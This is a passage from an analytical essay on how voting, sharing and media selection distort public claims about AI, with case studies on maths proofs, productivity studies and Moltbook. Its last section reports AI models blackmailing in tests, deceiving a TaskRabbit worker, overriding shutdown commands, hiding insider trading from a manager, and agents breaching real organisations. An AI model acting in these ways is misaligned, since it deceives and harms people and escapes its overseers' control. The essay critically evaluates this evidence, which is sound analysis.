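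False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some users followed them and others corrected them, and Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that these reactions cancelled out in the long run. On that site, at least, an unfair attempt to promote a comment was more likely to succeed than an attempt to bury one.

Herding also varied by subject. The researchers found it under politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none under IT, economics, fun or general news. The IT result is some reason to expect less herding over technical posts. A post about a benchmark might count as IT, but a post saying the same model will replace accountants might count as business. The site didn't sort comments by popularity, so a false upvote changed the number readers saw but didn't move the comment up the page. *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, a post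 on LessWrong, pointed out that the bias would probably be worse on a site that did sort them, as LessWrong does.

AI agents can also follow a crowd. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) adapted the music experiment for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He gave each agent the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and asked which it would read in full. The agents worked one after another in ten groups of 100. In five groups, each agent saw how many earlier agents in its group had chosen each paper.

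| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen at least once across five groups | 90 | 73 |
| Average number of papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers that received 80% of a group's choices, on average | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Every agent saw every abstract, in random order, so no paper was at a disadvantage because of its position on the page. The counts alone narrowed the agents' choices. Their favourite papers stayed much the same, but fewer agents chose other papers.

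Chupilkin then took 20 papers of middling popularity and started each one with five invented selections in ten new groups and with zero in ten others. Later agents chose a paper 60.00% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% of the time when it did not. Part of that gap may come from agents avoiding papers marked zero, rather than favouring those marked five. The experiment used one model at a low reasoning setting, and no agent had to spend time reading what it chose. Other models, or agents with a real research task, might pay less attention to the counts.

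None of these experiments used claims about AI. Unlike a preference for a song, a claim that a model repairs 62 out of 100 programs is either true or false. That should limit social influence among readers who can check the claim, but most people who see it on a front page don't have the programs, the harness or the time to do so.

### Do influential accounts raise citations?

One person with a large following can also draw early attention to a paper by sharing it. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied two X accounts that regularly share new machine-learning papers, one run by a user known as AK and the other by Aran Komatsuzaki. They collected more than 8,000 papers the accounts shared between December 2018 and October 2023. They matched most of these with papers from the same year and the same conference or journal,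 on similar topics and by authors with similar citation records.

According to the abstract, shared papers had two to three times as many citations as the matched ones. In the detailed figures, the ratio for AK is a little lower, at 1.7, with a median of 24 citations for the papers AK shared and 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the ratio is 2.6, with medians of 31 and 12.

The two men may be good at spotting papers that other researchers will want to cite. Matching can't rule this out, because it works only on features that Weissburg and colleagues recorded. They didn't match papers on whether the authors had released useful code or worked for a famous laboratory. They compared peer reviewers' scores for 939 of the pairs and found no significant difference. But reviewers may give a careful paper and an exciting one the same score, and the exciting one is more likely to attract both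 a post from AK and many citations.

Weissburg and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of sharing itself. Before correcting for hidden differences between papers, they found that a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more cited half and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. When they used review scores to correct for those differences, the estimates shrank but stayed above zero. The correction works only if the hidden differences affect review scores and citations to a similar degree, and excitement about a paper probably affects the two to different degrees.

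Only an experiment that picks papers at random could settle this. Weissburg and colleagues cite two randomised trials from other fields in which social media promotion had no detectable effect on citations. They argue that AI researchers use X much more, and the effect may well be larger for them. The two men's judgment must account for some of the 1.7 or 2.6, but without such a trial in machine learning, nobody can say how much.

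An older study shows how much a few papers can affect such figures. *How the Scientific Community Reacts to Newly Submitted Preprints* (Shuai, Pepe and Bollen, 2012) examined papers posted online before peer review. Among the 70 papers mentioned most on Twitter (now X), the correlation between mentions and early citations was 0.45. Without the top two, it fell to 0.26. Attention was also brief, with more than 80% of the papers mentioned on Twitter on only one day each.

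### Matt Shumer's essay

On February 10, 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job and warned that it threatened other jobs that people do at a computer. According to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, the essay had more than 20 million views within 24 hours, and *Fortune* republished it. Two days after publication, X showed 73 million views, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) calls X's figures "not-always-reliable". The total reportedly passed 80 million later. A view can mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so far fewer people may have read the whole 5,000-word essay.

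Shumer's main evidence was his own account of asking an AI tool for an app and getting tens of thousands of lines of working code, which the tool had tested itself. In *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Eadicicco reported for CNN that some experts doubted this account, partly because he was vague about the model and the app. Shumer told her that he mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and had been building an app of "medium to high complexity" as a test. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that it handled reliability poorly and gave no actual data. To judge whether the tool could do their own job, readers needed to know how often it failed.

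AI researchers had also accused Shumer in 2024 of exaggerating the performance of his company's model, and he apologised. That is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't make his later claim false. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) thought the essay irresponsible but agreed that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed. Eadicicco also cited an investment firm's estimate that only 3% of AI users paid for it, and people using free versions may not have seen what the paid coding tools could do. Shumer may have told many of them something true that they would not have found out for themselves.

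Some critics said AI had written the essay. According to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, the columnist Megan McArdle replied that, if so, the uproar would support Shumer's argument. If the critics were right, that would be good evidence that AI can help produce a popular essay, but weak evidence of what it can do in accountancy or law. A large audience also doesn't make one programmer's account of one app stronger evidence.

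### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humans obsolete. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also enthusiastic, but later called it a "dumpster fire", according to the Associated Press (2026).

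Karpathy had shared a post that asked for private spaces where humans couldn't see what the agents were saying. Business Today (2026) reported that *MIT Technology Review* found a human had written it while posing as a bot. Fortune (2026) described a researcher's check on the most viral screenshots about private communication. Two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. An expert quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) pointed out that even when a bot did write a post, a person had set up the bot and told it how to behave.

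In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the activity on Moltbook was human. Moltbook's agents normally ran on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent working alone should post at regular intervals. Someone prompting an agent by hand might make it post three times in ten minutes and then not again until the next day. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

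Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six viral themes. None came from a clearly autonomous account. The earliest posts on consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency promotion all came from accounts with irregular timing. Li also attributed the manifestos against humanity to people, mainly because they became about seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown of the site.

Irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author, since an agent on an unreliable computer would also post irregularly. Li's labels didn't match two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of the accounts' owners. He therefore relied on the shutdown, but he gives conflicting accounts of who came back first afterward. In one passage, he writes that people's agents did, because every agent needed its owner to log it in again. In another, he writes that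 the autonomous agents came back before people did, because they could return without their owners' help. The traced screenshots are better evidence of human involvement, though they cover only a few posts.

Tens of thousands of agents did read and answer one another, which was new on that scale, but there was little sign of the organised society that the screenshots suggested. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that four accounts had produced about a third of all comments in his earlier data. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely changed in response to one another or to feedback, and that none had a lasting influence on the others.

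People have no reason to screenshot a thread in which an agent posts and nobody answers. Most people therefore saw Moltbook through its strangest posts, and the people who shared those posts didn't have to show who had written them.

### Corrections and overlooked work

Voting and sharing can also bring people accurate work that no editor would have chosen. A researcher whose experiment failed can post the result the same afternoon, without first persuading a journal that a null result is worth publishing. Machine-learning conferences accept thousands of papers a year, far more than anyone can read, so someone has to pick a few. AK and Komatsuzaki picked mostly papers that a newspaper would have ignored, and they shared half of their picks within a day of release.

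Votes can also put a correction where readers will see it. If a company compares two scores from different harnesses, a programmer who has used both can explain the problem in a comment. If other programmers vote it to the top, everyone who opens the discussion will see the objection next to the claim. A newspaper reader might have to wait for a follow-up article, if there is one. Muchnik's experiment suggests that a few hostile early votes won't necessarily bury such a comment, because other users tend to correct them.

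Suppose a late correction starts with one vote when a mistaken comment already has 20. If voters looked only at the counts, as in the example of the two equal posts, the correction would have about one chance in a million of finishing ahead. So when a late correction does overtake a popular mistake, voters must be judging what it says, which is more likely on a site where many of them know the subject. But a correction in the comments can't help people who see only a screenshot of the original post somewhere else.

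## What became of claims that made headlines?

A correction has to get past the same companies, editors and readers as the claim it corrects. People have now had time to check several famous claims about AI, some of which made it look very capable and others of which made it look weak or useless. These claims are famous partly because people disputed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI claims fail.

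### GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Weil said the ten had been "open for decades". OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. He called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

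Bloom ran the list, so he could settle the question quickly, and OpenAI's competitors helped publicise his answer. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The argument distracted from a useful result, since finding a forgotten proof in scattered papers saves mathematicians work. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, saw such time-saving tasks as AI's most immediate use in his field.

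New claims soon made the episode weak evidence that AI couldn't solve Erdős problems. By June 2026, according to Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*, a 23-year-old without formal training in mathematics had claimed to have solved one with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had claimed that its AI had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. Experts were still debating how much such results meant.

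### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI made a much bigger claim on September 8, 2026, the day Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased system had proved that it can. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that as many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for about 88 hours.

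That day's headlines gave readers very different impressions. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) treated the matter as settled. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) emphasised the lack of public evidence, although OpenAI's post of the same date links to a paper and code. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026), in *Scientific American*, attributed the claim to OpenAI and mentioned the dispute around it.

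The code was in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the result was correct, largely because the code had passed this check. They found the 166-page paper almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

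*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) pointed out that passing Lean's check doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Its simplest example is a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra an argument that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and its code passed. Someone who knew only that the code had passed might have trusted the original argument.

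OpenAI's paper and code also differ. One step in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the code requires m + 5 and is therefore weaker. At another step, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but mathematicians still have to check the paper in the usual way. A headline saying researchers had found a mismatch in the proof could easily have given readers the opposite impression.

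The result is also narrower than "AI solved Navier–Stokes" suggests. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claimed to have solved the two that amount to a disproof. Its proof uses a smooth outside force to drive the fluid. On November 20 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have proved that a fluid can break down without one. When Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends.

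Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year before OpenAI's announcement, partly with OpenAI's Codex tool. Buckmaster asked whether the company's model had trained on their drafts and says he got no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's unpublished work, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Checking a proof in Lean can't show whether the model that produced it had trained on their work.

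### Solving 372 problems out of 4,000

On October 6 OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts by the same model, covering 372 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced solutions to at least 372. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

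OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of them, and a claimed full solution for about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, though the two figures may refer to different sets of problems. Solving 6% of problems that had defeated experts would be an extraordinary achievement, but the model would still have failed to solve most of them.

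OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the number of attempts, but it hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to list them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the model does badly in certain fields or fails unpredictably across all of them.

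OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10 another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence of a low error rate because experts have hardly read most of the papers. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

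In late November, mathematicians were still working through the results. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his research. But nobody had verified the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report.

Some early reports misstated how thoroughly the results had been checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that the company used the group's advice on how to release results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had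 not endorsed the findings.

Critics sometimes used weak evidence too. A mathematician at Monash University asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. She quoted the reply in an article that Superinteressante reprinted as *Matematicalipse*. Neither a chatbot's opinion nor a company's announcement is good evidence of whether a long proof is correct.

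OpenAI handled its next big claim differently. On October 26 it said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five outside physicists assessed it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists said they were satisfied on November 10, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They also said they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI still hadn't released. The result covers only half of the official prize problem.

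### What the mathematicians' statements say

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued in a September 22 *MIT Technology Review* column, "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", that AI companies' claims often become less convincing once independent experts check them. Bianet published the column in Turkish as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), Gebru and Bender cited a statement by hundreds of mathematicians warning that the industry had a commercial incentive to exaggerate.

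That wording matches the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians released in June. It advises policymakers to consult experts "rather than relying on press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results". The declaration came out about three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so it was not a verdict on that proof.

The column also says that mathematicians found OpenAI's results with Astra less original than they first appeared, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. This probably refers to ten results released in August, which Howlett (2026) covered in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI credits the Navier–Stokes proof to a newer model, and the experts NPR interviewed on the day the column appeared thought the proof was correct.

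More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a separate open letter in September. They accepted that AI had solved major problems, but objected that companies rushed to announce solutions without explaining the ideas or properly citing earlier work. They wrote that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed. The letter is poor evidence that AI can't do mathematics, because it criticises how companies use AI.

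### A materials study that MIT disowned

The mathematicians could read OpenAI's proofs, but outsiders had much less to examine in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT. It reported that after a large American company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it before any journal had accepted it.

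In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science took his doubts about the study to the two economists, who alerted MIT. In May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It didn't publish the review's findings, citing student privacy.

The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that AI speeds up the discovery of materials. It isn't evidence that AI fails to do so.

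### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, made a claim in the other direction. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

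The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown was very uncertain.

"AI slows programmers down" is a much broader claim than METR's finding. The programmers it studied had worked on their projects for about five years on average, and often knew things about the code that the AI didn't. METR warned that they didn't represent most software developers. The finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed may be more useful, because many reports of AI's benefits rest on such judgements.

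METR tried to update the result but ran into a selection effect, which it described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the new figures understate its benefit. METR thought AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data weak evidence of the size of the increase.

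People who still quote the 19% figure as a fact about current AI are citing a sound experiment, but it tested tools from early 2025. METR had no error to retract, so readers who saw the original headline may never see the update.

### One number from METR's chart

METR also publishes a popular chart of AI progress, based on a method that Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers estimate how long skilled people need to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time.

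In November 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes.

"Almost five hours" is the most striking of these numbers for a headline. It measures how long people take to do the tasks, but readers can easily mistake it for how long the model can work alone. The model may finish much faster. The 27 minutes is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised, though that figure also comes from METR's tasks, which are tidier than most office work.

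### The 95% of companies with no return

In 2025 MIT's NANDA group published *The GenAI Divide*, which stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Journalists reported this as 95% of company AI pilots failing. The figure spread quickly in August, when technology shares fell and investors were already nervous about a bubble.

The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. It described its figures as only "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews rather than company accounts. It reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

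By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 out of 20), and most of the 95% never ran one. The report's summary added to the confusion by also describing the 5% as a share of pilots. The report also found that about 40% of organisations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use, and that many employees used their own chatbot accounts at work. Savings from such use might never show up in a company's accounts as a return on AI.

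The group was also developing technology for connecting AI agents, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion that existing tools didn't adapt well enough. A Wharton School survey of about 800 business leaders later in 2025 found that roughly three-quarters saw positive returns. Managers who have championed an AI project may exaggerate its success, so that figure may also be unreliable. Neither survey gives a reliable failure rate for AI pilots.

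### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks but failed almost completely as the number grew. Their reasoning effort also fell as they approached that point. *The Guardian* reported a "complete accuracy collapse", and Gary Marcus asked whether the paper was a knockout blow to language models.

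A rebuttal called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* appeared within days, with Claude Opus listed as an author. It argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Many people shared it as a refutation. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, later said that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

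The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, but the one about space was only partly right. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. If each move takes about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models write), the answers need roughly 10,000 and 330,000 tokens. The models could write up to 64,000, so lack of space explains failure at fifteen disks but does not by itself explain failure at ten.

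In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran some of Apple's tests. Once they left out the impossible river crossings, the model easily solved very large ones, but it still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Apple had found a real weakness in those models, but part of its evidence was faulty, so "AI can't reason" and "Apple got it wrong" are both poor summaries of the outcome.

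### How far corrections travel

The best measurements of how corrections spread come from outside AI. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) tracked online attention to 3,851 scientific papers that were later retracted and compared it with attention to similar papers from the same journals that were not. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication, both in the news and on social media. By the time of the retraction, interest in the findings had already run out, and people were mostly discussing the retraction itself.

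Some readers had noticed problems early. Twitter posts about papers that journals later retracted were more often critical than posts about other papers. But people who had read about a finding months earlier and stopped following it had little reason to look for the criticism or the retraction.

A correction attached to a claim can work better. In *Rumor Cascades* (2014), Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues studied rumours on Facebook and looked for comments that linked to the fact-checking site Snopes. People were more likely to delete a rumour they had shared after someone posted such a link beneath it. But large rumours could collect hundreds of these comments and keep spreading.

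Both studies deal with fairly clear cases, in which a journal had withdrawn a paper or a fact-checker had examined a rumour. METR's update on programmers and the mismatch in OpenAI's proof are harder to convey, because neither overturns the original claim and explaining either takes longer than repeating the headline.

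## Does selection make AI look more dangerous than it is, or less?

The same companies, editors and readers filter claims that AI is dangerous and claims that it is useful. Frightening results attract attention, which can make AI look more dangerous than the full evidence would. But people who have such results often have reasons to keep them private, which can make AI look safer than it is.

### The blackmail tests

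In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models used blackmail. A model played an assistant at a fictional company and was given a goal. It read an email revealing that an employee who might get in the way of that goal was having an affair, and in some cases it threatened to expose him.

The blackmail story is easy to retell without the details of how the researchers built the scenario, which put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that people don't want it to have. Summerfield and his colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, point out that Anthropic acknowledged these details in its own supplementary material. They accept that the test shows models can produce blackmail, but argue that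 it reveals little about how often a model would do so in a less contrived situation.

Retellings of an older story about GPT-4 left out even more. OpenAI's system card reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model told the worker it was a blind person. *The New York Times* later used the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. As Summerfield and colleagues note, people who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model. Outsiders can't check what other hints the model received, because the prompts and transcript aren't public.

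The paper's title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which became famous as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas. Her trainers hadn't calculated how often such pairs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

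Some studies of scheming have no control condition to compare the alarming behaviour with. In one experiment, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then, halfway through, to shut themselves down. Some models overrode the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model's responses were inconsistent about as often, the shutdown result might only show that models handle conflicting instructions badly.

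Critics of these tests don't dismiss the danger, and they say their criticisms don't apply to every study. The researchers who run the tests also have a reasonable defence. One team, whose model traded shares on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager, called its example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Even a rare behaviour matters if people use a system enough. A model that carries out 10 million tasks a day and does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 would do so 100 times a day.

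Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. But an actor uses a prop gun, while an AI agent may have access to a company's real email, and someone who received a blackmail threat would hardly care whether the model was playing a part. The blackmail tests can't show how often models would behave this way without a researcher's script. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence that agents can do serious harm, since the target was a real company, but it isn't evidence about blackmail.

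### Do warnings advertise the product?

During the extinction warnings of September 2026, sceptics argued that frightening claims make AI companies' products sound powerful. Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay first published by the campaign group Pull The Plug. When a company's staff say its technology could kill everyone, the company gets a lot of free coverage, which implies that the technology is extraordinary.

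Jones supports the argument with a list of failed predictions by technology executives, including Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone within two years. The list is a good reason to distrust executives' forecasts in general, but it can't refute a warning about the end of the decade, which hasn't arrived. Jones also thinks AI could pose serious risks by building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure, so the essay is mainly an objection to exaggeration.

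Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview allows a partial test of the advertising theory. Anthropic limited access to the model until it could resolve the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Calling a product too dangerous to release flatters it, so a sceptic had good reason to doubt the claim. But in independent tests by the AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts.

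Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A simulation also can't show how the model would do against every real network. Still, three complete successes in ten attempts would be very surprising if Anthropic had invented the model's hacking ability for publicity. An attacker who can keep trying also doesn't need a higher success rate. The check supports Anthropic's claims about the model, but it can't establish Anthropic's motives for making them.

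Some of Anthropic's other findings would not help advertise its models. Hindustan Times reports that experts with PhDs who used Mythos planned complex virology experiments faster and better than experts who used only the internet, but every plan contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models' responses also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

AI companies sometimes push back on frightening stories about their models. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that chatbots had given biosecurity experts detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic played down the report, according to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. Anthropic's head of safety policy said plausible text was very different from what someone would need to act.

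This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which any frightening story helps to sell AI, but not against a narrower one. Companies may talk more readily about future dangers than about faults in products they already sell, because warnings about how powerful AI will become make them look impressive, while reports that their current chatbots give dangerous answers make them look careless.

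### Incidents that come to light months later

The public can't try the most capable models until companies release them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased system, and few people had access to Mythos Preview. Someone who judges AI's risk by using a free chatbot may be seeing a much weaker model than the ones companies are testing.

Many safety tests are also confidential. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist quoted in the *Times* report, had tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. Futurism reported that he refused to name the company or the pathogen because he didn't want to inspire anyone to try it. His refusal was responsible, but readers can't find out which chatbot he tested, and other scientists can't check whether its advice would have worked. Secrecy can therefore hide a real danger or keep an exaggerated claim from being corrected.

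News of a serious incident may take months to come out, as several cases from 2026 show.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | July 30, when Anthropic disclosed it | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Incident in a Google test | May | September, when Google confirmed it | About four months |
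| AI access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10, in a report to the Australian government | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed it | Three to five days |

Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July, and the Hugging Face dates appear in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

A company may take a long time to disclose an incident without having hidden it, because it may not notice the incident at first and then needs time to investigate and to close the gap that allowed it. OpenAI established on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. The news came out quickly because an outside organisation noticed the attack and chose to announce it. When only the developer knows about an incident, the public depends on the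 developer to report it.

Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the table can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed. But it does show how incomplete the public record can be at a given time. On September 1, someone following the news could have known about the Anthropic and Hugging Face incidents but probably not about the other two.

Late disclosure can later have the opposite effect. The four incidents began between April and July but became public between July and September, two of them in September, the same month as the extinction warnings. A reader could easily have thought that AI had suddenly become more dangerous that month, even though some of the incidents were months old.

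### A biology trial with an inconclusive result

Relman told the *Times* that the chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, with a "deviousness and cunning" he found "chilling", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). An expert can recognise dangerous information in an answer, but it is much harder to judge from the answer whether a beginner could use it.

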